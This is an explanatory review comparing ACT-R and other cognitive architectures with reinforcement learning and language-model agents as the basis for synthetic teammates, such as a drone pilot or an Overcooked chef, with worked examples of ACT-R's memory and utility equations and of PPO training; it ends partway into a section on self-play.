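# Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R versus machine learning as the basis for synthetic teammates

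## What a synthetic teammate is and the two ways to build one

A synthetic teammate is a software agent that has its own role in a team with people, acting and communicating as a member. Developers build these agents in two ways. Some take a cognitive architecture, a computer program that implements a theory of the human mind, and add knowledge about the job. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational), developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best-known architectures. Others use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour by repeatedly adjusting itself to improve a score or fit a body of data.

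*Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers, 2016) describes a laboratory version of a drone mission in which a pilot, a navigator and a photographer work together to photograph targets on the ground. The setup copies parts of the US Air Force's Predator control station. Each person sits in front of two monitors, and the three communicate by typed messages during a 40-minute mission. The pilot sets the airspeed, altitude, course and next waypoint, and must stay within speed and altitude limits that the other two supply.

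When software takes the pilot's role, holding a height and a heading is the easy part, since autopilots already do it. The program also has to work out from a chat message that the photographer needs the aircraft lower, and act in time. If nobody has sent the next waypoint, it has to ask the right person for it. A pilot that flew well but never answered messages would ruin the mission. Myers's group built a synthetic pilot on ACT-R that could both fly and communicate, and teams that flew with it scored about as well as all-human teams.

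The first use for these agents was training, because live team training requires every member of the team to be present. Schaafstal, Lyons and Stroomer set out to remove this bottleneck in *Training Teams with Simulated Teammates*. When someone is missing, organisers usually pay an expert to play the part. *Using a Community of Intelligent Synthetic Entities to Support Operational Team Training*, by Zachary, Santarelli and colleagues, is aimed at naval aviators, who need to practise teamwork while on deployment, where a full set of colleagues and experts may be hard to assemble.

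### Teammate or tool

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tools from teammates by comparing an autopilot with a wingman. A pilot readily trusts his life to an autopilot, which performs a rigid function that he can easily check. The same pilot would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. Relying on a wingman means giving up control in the belief that the wingman will help when needed and understands the threats in the same way as the pilot.

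Lyons and colleagues prefer to define a synthetic teammate as a machine that takes on a role within the team and communicates with its teammates. These criteria are easier to check than autonomy. Since all these machines run algorithms, they concede that the line between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder". Greater autonomy is also not quite enough to set the wingman apart. They give the example of a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and steers around people, yet has no apparent social relationship with any of them.

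Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teaming and found five main types of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decide whom to let into a building; another paper studies the drone crew. Hughes and Habli distinguish a team from tool use by two features: the members' results depend on one another's actions, and the team lasts for more than one interaction. By that standard, much of the literature is not about teams, or at least is about a limited kind of teammate. In 18 of the studies, the human's job was to accept or reject an AI recommendation and make the final decision, so the results are only indirect evidence about a synthetic pilot.

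### What "human-aligned" means for a teammate

A human-aligned teammate acts in ways that fit its human partner's goals, preferences and expectations, but it need not act like a human. A game from *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. A person and an agent chase moving targets for a joint score, and a target disappears once either of them catches it. All five agents are variations on one planning algorithm. One leaves alone any target the person is already pursuing, which accommodates the person but does not closely copy how people play. Another chooses targets without regard to the person. Mayer and colleagues treat imitating recorded human play as a separate design choice, one that is resource-intensive and tends to perform worse than training in simulation.

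Myers argues that a trainee who practises with a flawless partner that never hesitates will come to expect flawless partners in the field. The trainee's goal is to be ready for real colleagues, who forget things and take time to reply, so a training partner should fail the way people do. This argument does not apply to an agent that helps to fly real missions, where a simulated memory lapse would be hard to defend. Myers leaves open whether every synthetic teammate needs to be this human-like.

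The same split also divides research on cognitive architectures. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) distinguishes programs that should make the same errors as people from programs that should simply reach correct conclusions. ACT-R comes from the tradition that tries to match human errors.

### Rules inside a theory of the mind

A symbol, in this setting, is a token that stands for something, such as a waypoint's name or the word "furnace". A rule pairs a condition on such symbols with an action. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reproduce a classic example, a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote as four rules in 1972:

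- If the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees, stop.
- If it is below 32 degrees, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- If it is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72 degrees and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

The technical name for such a rule is a production. Anyone can read these four and predict most of what the thermostat will do. But if the room is at 30 degrees and the furnace is off, the second and third rules both match, and the list doesn't specify which goes first. This matters little with four rules, but a pilot might need hundreds, and the program must then have a general way to choose among them. It must also have somewhere to store facts and a way to perceive and act.

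A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memory, perception, action and learning mechanisms, meant as a theory of how the mind works. Designers must write the task knowledge, or the agent must learn it. Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) stress in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* that an architecture produces no behaviour by itself. A synthetic pilot built on ACT-R, for example, also needs many facts and rules about flying, such as a rule to ask the navigator for the next waypoint if the aircraft has reached the current one and no message names the next.

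Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn against confusing an architecture with the agents built on it, because an agent may use only some of the architecture's abilities and may have others that the architecture lacks. For example, one well-known agent built on Soar, the other leading architecture of this family, has a perceptual system that Soar does not provide. The success or failure of one ACT-R teammate is therefore not automatically a success or failure of ACT-R.

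### Networks fitted to a score or to data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a synthetic drone pilot, the inputs might be speed, height and distance to the next waypoint. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through more layers that do the same, until it produces a number for each possible action. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs improve.

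When a network of this sort picks an agent's actions, it is the agent's policy, the function that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a number that the designer defines so that good results raise it. In the drone laboratory, the team score could serve as the reward. It starts at 1000 and falls with every penalty for alarms, warnings, missed waypoints and missing photographs. A designer could let a policy fly thousands of simulated missions to improve that score. The designer would not write any rules about waypoints, but would still have to decide what the network observes, who its practice partners are, and whether the score captures what the team wants.

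A designer can also use data instead of a reward, either by fitting a policy to recordings of human pilots or by starting with a large language model (LLM), a network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Sumers and colleagues define an LLM agent as a system that puts such a model in a loop with its surroundings. Software turns each observation into text, the model produces text that names an action, and the software carries the action out. A synthetic pilot built this way would take in instrument readings and chat messages and produce control settings and replies. LLMs are attractive for teamwork because they already have a command of English, which designers of a rule-based pilot have to build.

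### How the two lines developed

Productions began in mathematical logic, where Emil Post used them in 1943 to study string rewriting. Newell saw that they could describe human thought. John Anderson, who created ACT-R, said in a 2011 interview with Carnegie Mellon University that work on production systems was perhaps the main reason he moved there, and that Newell's idea of a cognitive architecture was the other major influence on him. Newell made the full case for such an architecture in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Psychology had many small models of single tasks, but he wanted one set of mechanisms to account for all of cognition, and he offered Soar as a candidate.

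Soar and ACT-R have much the same structure but different aims. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes ACT-R's primary purpose as modelling human behaviour and Soar's as supporting capable general agents. By the late 1990s, Soar programs were flying simulated planes and helicopters in military exercises. Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's developers, later began Sigma at the University of Southern California. Sigma is a similar architecture built on probabilistic models and neural networks. It learns by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments commonly used to train neural networks.

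Cognitive architectures nonetheless became less popular within AI. Sumers and colleagues say this was because the architectures needed many rules in advance and suited only domains that logical statements can describe. Deep RL, in which the policy is a many-layered network, drew wide attention in 2015, when DeepMind published a system that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. LLM agents followed from about 2022. At first they used the model only to pick actions, but they soon used it to reason, plan and manage a long-term memory as well.

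One laboratory followed the same course. Ustun and colleagues initially argued that cognitive architectures, Sigma in particular, were the way to control synthetic characters. By the time of *Training Synthetic AI Agents to Work (Well) With Humans* (Ustun, 2025), the group had shifted towards multi-agent RL combined with language models because it wanted characters that learn from experience. Research on cognitive architectures continues, though. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines using language models to translate programs between the two architectures. Four years earlier, Laird had judged this translation impossible to automate.

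### Why "symbolic versus learning" is the wrong contrast

Describing the cognitive-architecture camp as writing rules and the machine-learning camp as learning misrepresents both.

ACT-R learns in several ways, some of them numerical. Every production has a utility, a learned value that helps determine which production fires when several match. Laird explains that when a reward arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of every production that has fired since the previous reward, using a form of temporal-difference learning, a standard RL technique. Every chunk (a single fact or remembered event) has an activation, which rises with recent and frequent use and makes the chunk easier to retrieve. ACT-R can also create new productions by merging two that fire in sequence. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, in *ACT-R*, therefore call it a hybrid architecture. Researchers on teaming also group the two traditions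 together. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list RL among the field's theoretical models alongside instance-based learning, a theory of decision from experience that uses ACT-R's memory equations.

LLM agents store much of the information they use as ordinary text. Sumers and colleagues describe these agents using memory types from the older cognitive architectures: working memory for the current situation, episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for skills. Some agents improve without any change to their weights by writing down reflections on past episodes, as *MAPLE* (2026) notes of the agent design Reflexion. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) finds, however, that skills are mostly implicit in the weights or else scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and scripts.

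A more useful comparison asks what people fix by hand, what changes with experience or data, and in what form the result ends up.

| Agent | People fix | Experience or data changes | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R agent | The architecture, plus starting rules and facts | Utilities and activations; new facts and rules | Readable rules and facts, each with numbers attached |
| RL agent | The reward, the network's inputs and layout, the practice partners | The weights | Weights |
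| LLM agent | The prompt, the tools and the loop around the model | The weights during training; notes, plans and stored skills during use | Weights, plus readable text |

The third column lists what is possible, and a given agent may use little of it. Ustun and colleagues reviewed characters that ran on Soar and ACT-R, including military pilots and a player of the computer game Quake II, and found that none embodied probabilistic reasoning or learning. This is compatible with Laird's account of what the architectures can do, since the mechanisms were available but the builders managed without them. It is therefore more informative to ask what a particular ACT-R agent learned while doing its task than whether ACT-R can learn.

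### Three questions for a builder

Anyone building a synthetic pilot will first want to know how much work each approach takes. Ustun, a laboratory director explaining a change of method, complains that rule-based characters in military simulations are slow and costly to create, even at their present, minimal level of intelligence. Even Myers, whose ACT-R pilot was a success, reports that it took over a decade and millions of dollars. Learned agents instead require work on rewards, simulators and data, and whether the total is smaller has to be checked case by case.

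Adaptation matters because teams stay together. Over several missions a navigator may develop habits, such as sending waypoints late or in batches, and a human pilot would adjust to them. All three kinds of agent can also adjust in some way, but they differ in how much experience they need and in whether they keep learning after training ends.

After a failed mission, an instructor will ask why the synthetic pilot flew past the target. Sumers and colleagues contrast production systems, whose rules a person can read, with LLMs, whose billions of parameters nobody can interpret and whose outputs also vary by chance. The contrast is largely fair, though a very large set of readable rules can also be hard to follow, especially when their utilities change. LLM agents are only partly open to inspection. The instructor can read the agent's notes in plain English, but the step from those notes to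 the missed turn happened in the model's weights, which the instructor can't read.

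## How an ACT-R agent remembers, chooses and learns

An ACT-R agent selects which chunks and productions to use at a given moment based on numbers attached to them. For a drone pilot, one chunk might record that waypoint H follows waypoint G, with a slot for each name, and one production might be "if the aircraft has reached G, recall what follows G".

### One cycle

Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, divide the agent into modules that work in parallel. A visual module finds and identifies objects on the screen, a manual module moves the hands, a declarative module searches long-term memory, and a goal module tracks what the agent is trying to do. Each module puts its results in a buffer, which holds one chunk. Productions can read the buffers but nothing else inside the modules. Anderson and colleagues compare this to how people are aware of the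 fact they have just recalled, but not of everything in their long-term memory.

Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, explain the cycle with a production for a child who is learning to count. If waypoints replace the numbers, the same production lets a pilot run through a memorised route:

1. The modules fill the buffers. The goal buffer holds a chunk with G as the current waypoint. The retrieval buffer, which belongs to declarative memory, holds the chunk "after G comes H".
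2. The architecture compares the productions with the buffers. The route production needs a current waypoint in the goal buffer and a chunk in the retrieval buffer that starts from the same waypoint. Both are there, so the production matches.
3. One production fires. If several match, the architecture selects one of them. Firing usually takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time, and no other production can match until it is over.
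4. The production acts. It can change a buffer's contents, clear a buffer or send a request to a module. This one changes the current waypoint to H and requests the chunk that starts from H.

When the new chunk arrives, the production matches again. A request runs in the background, so other productions can fire before the chunk arrives. Movements work the same way. A production sends the manual module a request to press a key, and the module carries it out while the cycle continues.

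### Why the timing is human-like

Each module does much of its work in parallel. The visual module processes the whole visual field at once, and the declarative module searches many memories at once. But the declarative module's buffer holds only one chunk, so the agent can recall only one memory at a time. The agent can also fire only one production per cycle. If a chat message and an altitude alarm both call for a response, one has to wait.

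The durations come from research on people. Several architectures, including Soar, have converged on about 50 milliseconds as the shortest cycle of thought. In ACT-R, moving attention to an object and identifying it takes 85 milliseconds by default. A key press takes another 200 or 350 milliseconds after the production fires, depending on how much of the movement has to be prepared. A computer could do all this far faster, but ACT-R includes the delays because, according to the theory, people have them. They also keep a synthetic pilot from answering messages faster than any human colleague could.

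Some experiments seem to count against the bottleneck. Schumacher and colleagues trained people to name the pitch of a tone aloud and to press a key for the position of a shape. When people did the tasks separately, the tone response took 445 milliseconds on average and the shape response 279. When they did both at once, the times were 456 and 283, so the tasks barely slowed each other. Anderson and colleagues explain that a tone takes longer to detect than a position, so the two productions rarely need to fire at the same time. They predict that two well-practised tasks will delay each other by at most 50 milliseconds if they use different senses and different muscles. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry later found some interference, probably 20 to 40 milliseconds at worst, but still argued that there was no central bottleneck. The data fit ACT-R, but an effect this small is weak evidence for it.

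### What makes a memory available

A request to declarative memory is a partial description, such as "what the navigator did when we reached a waypoint". Several chunks may fit it, and the agent retrieves the one with the highest activation, as long as that activation is above a threshold.

Most of a chunk's activation comes from its history. The base-level activation B is

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

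where n is the number of times the agent has used the chunk, t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each use, d is the rate of decay, and ln is the natural logarithm. The usual value of d is 0.5. Each use leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then more slowly: it is worth 1 after one second, 0.5 after four seconds and 0.1 after a hundred. The formula adds up the traces and takes the logarithm.

The equation is based on a study by Anderson and Schooler of how often things recur in the environment. They found that the equation tracks the log odds that an item will come up again, given when it came up before. On this view, forgetting is reasonable because the agent loses access to items it probably won't need. Whitehill's *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, objects that the ACT-R literature uses terms like "log odds" without proving that they describe the quantities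 accurately. This matters less to an engineer, since retrieval depends only on the numbers, than to someone who wants to claim that human memory is optimal.

The present situation also raises the activation of related chunks. The full activation A is

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₘSₘ + noise

where m is the number of items in the current goal, each W is the share of attention that an item gets (normally 1/m), and each S is the strength of the link from that item to the chunk. The link strength is a constant, often about 2, minus the logarithm of the number of facts linked to the item. If the agent has one fact about the navigator, the link is worth 2. If it has three, each link is worth only about 0.9. The more the agent knows about a partner, the less the thought of that partner helps it to recall any one fact.

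People show the same effect. Pirolli and Anderson had participants practise sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days, with each person and each place appearing in either one sentence or three. Participants recognised a sentence more slowly when its person and place also appeared in other sentences, and they got faster with practice. Their recognition times correlated at 0.986 with ACT-R's predictions. Anderson and colleagues estimated two numbers from the data, but these only rescaled the predictions, so they could not have produced the correlation.

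The noise is a random number that changes from one retrieval to the next. Because of it, a chunk has only a certain chance of clearing the threshold:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

Here A is the activation without the noise, τ is the threshold, s sets the size of the noise and e is about 2.718. Anderson and colleagues give 0.4 as a typical value for s. A successful retrieval takes

T = F × e^(−A)

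seconds, where F is a scaling constant, so weaker memories take longer to arrive. F and τ vary a good deal from model to model, but they tend to vary together, in such a way that a chunk right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds.

### Recalling what a partner did

Suppose a synthetic pilot has two memories of what happens at a waypoint. In the first, the navigator sends the next waypoint unprompted, and the pilot used this memory 10, 40 and 90 seconds ago. In the second, the navigator sends nothing until the pilot asks, which happened once, 5 seconds ago. With d = 0.5 and no help from the context, the first memory has traces of 0.316, 0.158 and 0.105, which add up to 0.580. The logarithm of that sum is about −0.55. The second memory has a single trace of 0.447, and its logarithm is about −0.80.

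The prompt navigator therefore has the edge, but noise can reverse the order. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, give a common formula for the chance that one memory wins against others:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/c) / (e^(A₁/c) + e^(A₂/c) + …)

where c is the noise s multiplied by the square root of 2. With s = 0.25, the pilot recalls the prompt navigator about 68% of the time and the silent one about 32%. Two pilots with identical histories could therefore act differently at the same waypoint, and so could one pilot on two occasions.

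The odds also move as time passes, even if nothing else happens:

| Time since the silence | Activation of "sent it unprompted" | Activation of "had to be asked" | Chance of recalling "sent it unprompted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | −0.38 | 0.00 | 25% |
| 5 seconds | −0.55 | −0.80 | 68% |
| 65 seconds | −1.20 | −2.09 | 92% |

Just after the lapse, the pilot mostly expects another one. A minute later, it expects the usual behaviour again. Memory decay produces this change, so nobody had to write a rule for how long a colleague's lapse should affect the pilot's expectations.

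Whether the pilot recalls either memory also depends on the threshold, τ. If τ is −1, then at the five-second mark the first memory would exceed it about 86% of the time and the second about 69%, with retrieval times of roughly 0.22 and 0.29 seconds. With a much higher threshold, the pilot would usually recall neither, and the designer would need a production for that case too.

Two features of ACT-R's memory make it harder to build a pilot that learns about its partner. First, according to Laird, ACT-R stores a chunk in declarative memory when the chunk leaves a buffer. Because silence puts nothing on the screen, the pilot will remember that the navigator sent nothing only if a production detects the absence and builds a chunk to record it. Second, Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, describe a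 memory's activation as reflecting the history of both encoding and retrieval. A pilot that keeps recalling its partner's old habit therefore strengthens that memory without new evidence, which could make the pilot slower to adapt when the partner changes.

The pilot's productions also can't read or change a memory's activation, the number that represents its strength. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the numbers attached to it. Productions can measure how long a retrieval took, which is an indirect clue to the memory's strength. A pilot that is meant to tell the navigator how sure it is would need productions that use such clues.

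### Choosing a production and learning from reward

When several productions match, their utilities decide which one fires. Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, give the current learning rule:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

U(n) is the production's utility after its nth use, U(n−1) is its utility before that, R(n) is the reward it receives, and α is the learning rate, 0.2 by default. The term in brackets is the difference between the reward and the previous utility, which is an estimate based on earlier rewards. At the default learning rate, each update moves the utility a fifth of the way toward the latest reward.

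R(n) is the reward the designer sets minus the time in seconds between the production's firing and the reward, according to *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of teaching notes. If the reward is 10, a production that fired three seconds before it receives 7, and one that fired eight seconds before it receives 2.

The choice itself is noisy. The probability that production i fires is

Pᵢ = e^(Uᵢ/t) / (e^(U₁/t) + e^(U₂/t) + …)

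where the sum runs over all the productions that match and t sets the amount of noise. Anderson and colleagues typically use a t of about 0.5.

Two productions might match when the pilot has no next waypoint, one that asks the navigator and one that waits. Both start with a utility of 0, so each has an even chance. The pilot happens to ask, and three seconds later a reward of 10 arrives. The utility of asking rises to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, and the pilot will now ask about 94% of the time. A second identical success raises the utility to 2.52, and further ones bring it closer to 7.

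If the designer had set the reward at 1 instead of 10, the same success would have counted as 1 − 3 = −2. The utility of asking would have fallen to −0.4 and the chance of asking to about 31%, so the pilot would have learned from a success to ask less often. Because rewards and time are measured in the same units here, a designer who sets the reward is also deciding how many seconds a photograph is worth.

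This way of choosing is meant to resemble how people choose, and it is not always efficient. In an experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, when one lit 90% of the time and the other 10%. The best strategy is to choose the more likely button every time, but people don't. An ACT-R model of the task would have settled at choosing it 86% of the time, and so guessed right about 79% of the time, instead of the 90% it would get by always choosing that button.

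The theory of utility is also less settled than the theory of memory. The button model used an older equation, which set a production's utility as its estimated chance of success multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the time it takes. *Introduction to ACT R* lists that equation and a later replacement before the current one, and says there is no strong theory or evidence for any particular one. Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, call the base-level equation the most successful and most frequently used part of ACT-R.

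### How practice merges productions

Utility learning only ranks productions that the agent already has. Production compilation makes new ones by merging two that fire one after the other. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a memory test in which a person sees the word "vanilla" and must type the number that goes with it, 7. At first, one production requests the number that goes with the word, and a second types whatever number is retrieved. Compilation merges them into a single production that types 7 when the word is "vanilla", so the agent no longer has to retrieve the number from memory.

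Practice can't merge two productions if the second has to wait for perception or movement. If one production requests the identity of a word on the screen and the next acts on it, a merged rule would have to act before the agent had seen the word. Anderson and colleagues remark that the agent would then be hallucinating.

A new production starts with a low utility, so it does not replace its parents straight away. Its utility rises each time the parents fire and the architecture recreates the merged rule. After enough repetitions, the new rule competes with its parents and usually wins because it is faster.

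The best demonstration comes from a job much like a teammate's. Anderson and colleagues had 16 people play an air-defence coordinator on a Navy ship, who must identify aircraft on a radar screen and enter the result with function keys. They played ten six-minute scenarios on each of two days, and their average rose from 12.1 identifications in the first scenario to 30.4 in the last, out of a possible 32. The ACT-R model started with the instructions, stored as chunks, and only general productions for looking up an instruction and carrying it out. Compilation gradually turned these into direct responses. At first, the model took 1.738 seconds between the last classification key and the save key, because it had to recall the instruction and search the menu. By the end it took 0.300 seconds. The model's speed-up followed the participants' fairly closely in all five parts of the task.

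Anderson and colleagues estimated only two values from these data, the retrieval threshold and the time to understand a word on the menu. They also made the task easier for the model, which never forgot an instruction and received its instructions in a stilted format because it could not process ordinary English. The model worked alone, so the experiment does not show that an agent can learn to coordinate with a partner in this way. A compiled rule could even hinder coordination. If a pilot agent has merged "look up what the navigator wants" and the answer into one rule, it will keep acting on that answer after the navigator wants something else, until another rule outcompetes the old one.

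### Deciding from remembered outcomes

Instance-based learning (IBL) uses ACT-R's memory equations to make decisions without a separate production for each option. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere set out the theory in 2003 to explain how people make a series of decisions that depend on each other. Its basic unit is an instance, which records a situation, an action and the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues give the current version. For each available action, the agent works out the activation of every relevant instance, turns the activations into retrieval probabilities with the formula that gave 68% above, and computes a blended value:

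V = P₁x₁ + P₂x₂ + … + Pₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes the agent remembers for that action and P₁ to Pₙ are their retrieval probabilities. The agent then takes the action with the highest V and stores the result as a new experience.

The navigator's two memories can serve as instances. Suppose waiting for the next waypoint was worth 10 points on the three occasions when it came unprompted and −10 on the one occasion when it did not. Asking is always worth 4, since it works but takes time. Five seconds after the lapse, ignoring the random noise in each activation, the value of waiting is 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 10, or about 3.5. This is less than 4, so the IBL agent asks. An agent that weighted the four outcomes equally would wait, because their average is 5. A minute later the value of waiting is back up to about 8.5, and the IBL agent waits too.

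The agent must also judge situations it has not met before. The activation formula in IBL penalizes differences between the remembered situation and the present one, so the pilot can draw on what happened at similar waypoints. If an action has no relevant instances, the agent uses a default value that the designer sets. If the default is higher than any real outcome, the agent will try every action at least once.

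Utility learning compresses a production's whole past into one number. IBL keeps the separate outcomes, so one surprising event can count heavily for a few seconds without permanently shifting an average. However, the stored memory keeps growing, which slows the calculations. The software library *SpeedyIBL* addresses this by processing many instances at once. Nguyen and colleagues argue that IBL models, unlike machine learning, need no large training sets because they learn from their own experience. That is true of the choice among options, but someone still has to define the options, the features of a situation and the outcomes. IBL is also only a theory of choice. An agent can use it to decide whether to ask the navigator a question, but needs other components to interpret the reply.

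### How Soar differs

Soar has the same general layout, but Laird identifies several differences that matter to a builder. ACT-R's productions can test only the contents of a fixed set of buffers, whereas Soar's working memory has no size limit, so a Soar pilot could keep the entire route and all recent messages there. Soar chooses between operators, such as "ask for a waypoint", rather than between single rules. Separate rules propose an operator, compare it with alternatives and carry it out, and many of these rules can fire in parallel before Soar selects one operator. If no operator is proposed, or if Soar's knowledge does not favour one over another, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subgoal to resolve it. The agent can use the subgoal to plan or to consider a teammate's point of view. When the subgoal produces a result, a process called chunking, which is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks,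 compresses the reasoning into a new rule. Soar can use that rule the next time, while ACT-R must learn a merged production repeatedly before it takes over from the originals. Soar's faster learning is useful to an engineer but less like a person's. Laird reports that to model human skill learning closely, his group had to modify Soar so that it also needed repetition.

### What a designer still has to supply

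Since ACT-R does nothing without task knowledge, the designer of a synthetic pilot must decide which kinds of chunk to use and which slots each has. If the chunk for a message has no slot for its sender, the pilot can never learn that one partner is more reliable than another. The designer must also write the starting productions, or at least instructions and productions that can interpret them, and decide which events bring a reward and how large it is. Decay, noise, threshold and learning rate are among the most important parameters to set, and Stocco and colleagues count dozens more.

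Dulam and Dancy's model shows how much of this modelers set by hand. They built an ACT-R version of a person who plays a game with a computer partner. The two can trap a pig together for 25 points, or the player can leave through an exit for 5, and every move costs 1. Dulam and Dancy set the model's rewards to match these values and wrote its strategies for when to give up on the partner, what to do when something blocks the way, and how to approach the pig. One strategy was to turn on the spot next to the pig until the partner arrived. Only 79 of the 935 participants did this, so Dulam and Dancy lowered the base-level activation of the chunks for that strategy, trying −0.3 and −0.2 before settling on −0.15.

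They then compared the model's cumulative scores with those of real players. The model accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation in the scores of White participants and of a combined group from other backgrounds, depending on what players had been told about the partner, but for less than half of the variation in the scores of Black participants. Even the high figures are weak evidence that the model plays as people do, because most players gain points in most rounds and cumulative scores therefore rise under many different strategies.

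### What the theory claims about people

ACT-R is meant to match how the human mind works as well as the results of human behaviour. Anderson and colleagues propose that its parts correspond to parts of the brain. They link the goal buffer to a region of the prefrontal cortex and the productions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The timing equations are meant to predict how long people take, so a model that gives the right answer in the wrong time counts as a failure.

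Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that most models in psychology, including several of their own, rely on "postdiction", meaning that researchers collect the data first and then adjust the parameters until the model fits. A synthetic teammate has to behave sensibly in situations for which nobody has data yet, so Anderson and colleagues want parameters that stay the same from one task to the next. The decay rate of 0.5 largely meets this standard, but the retrieval threshold does not. Stocco and colleagues object that none of 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years evaluated its model by likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model. The papers used cruder measures, such as the correlation between the model's output and the data, which can favour the wrong parameters.

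Even a well-tested model describes people in general, not the particular members of a team. In *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) put 24 aircrew in a flight simulator and presented them with alerts and radio messages. An ACT-R model of how a pilot should respond matched what individual pilots did 72% of the time. When the model also received brain recordings that indicated whether the pilot had registered an alert as relevant, which no general theory of memory could have supplied, the figure rose to 87%.

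## How a teammate is trained by reinforcement learning or built on a language model

An RL pilot would learn by flying simulated missions for a score, but most research on RL teammates uses a simpler simulation, the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, and each delivery earns points for both. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training.

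### The cooperative Markov game

Researchers describe a task like this as a cooperative Markov game. The two-player version has six parts:

- S is the set of possible states. One state records where both chefs are, what they are holding and what is in each pot.
- A is the set of actions open to each player.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
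- R gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions.
- ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- H is the number of steps in a game.

"Markov" means that the next state of the game depends only on the current state and the two players' actions, and "cooperative" means that both players receive the same reward.

The expected return of a policy π with a partner policy π′ is

J(π, π′) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H]

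where r₀ to r_H are the rewards at each step and E is the average over everything left to chance, including both players' choices. Many researchers also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is usually 0.99. A soup delivered 100 steps from now then counts for about 37% of a soup delivered immediately.

Training searches for the policy π that maximises J. But J also depends on the partner's policy π′, and the designer controls only π. The designer therefore has to choose which partners π′ to train π with, and the methods below differ mainly in that choice.

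A model of a drone crew must also account for what each member can't see, since the pilot can't see the photographer's screen. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a partially observable version of the game, in which each agent receives only its own observations and acts on the history of what it has observed and done.

### From an observation to a change in the weights

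Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train their Overcooked agents in a typical way:

1. The policy receives an observation. Here it is the kitchen grid in 26 layers of zeros and ones, with one layer for the pots, for example, and another for the plates.
2. The network turns the observation into a probability for each of six actions: moving in four directions, staying put, and "interact", which picks things up or puts them down. A recurrent layer, which carries numbers over from one step to the next, gives the network a memory of the game so far. The software then draws an action according to the probabilities.
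3. The simulator carries out both chefs' actions and returns the new state and the reward. A delivered soup earns 20 points. An untrained policy would hardly ever deliver one by luck, so it also earns 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up finished soup.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect from each state. An action's advantage, Â, is roughly how much better things went than the critic expected.
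5. After a batch of steps, the software adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

The usual rule for the last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change small. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(q × Â, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where q is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps q within the stated limits. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, suppose a chef had a 30% chance of putting an onion in the pot and the game then went better than expected. PPO will favour raising that chance to 36%, but there is no further gain from going higher until the next batch. If the game had gone worse than expected, the limit would be 24%.

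The loop has to run a very large number of times. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 kitchens in parallel and trained each agent for 3 billion steps, equal to 15 million of the 200-step games they later asked people to play. This took about a day. After training, the weights stay fixed. The recurrent layer still responds to what happens within a game, but its state is normally reset before the next one.

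### Self-play and the ten levers

The easiest practice partner to provide for a policy is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, produced champion programs at chess and Go. In a cooperative game, however, two copies can converge on a way of playing that no other partner would expect.

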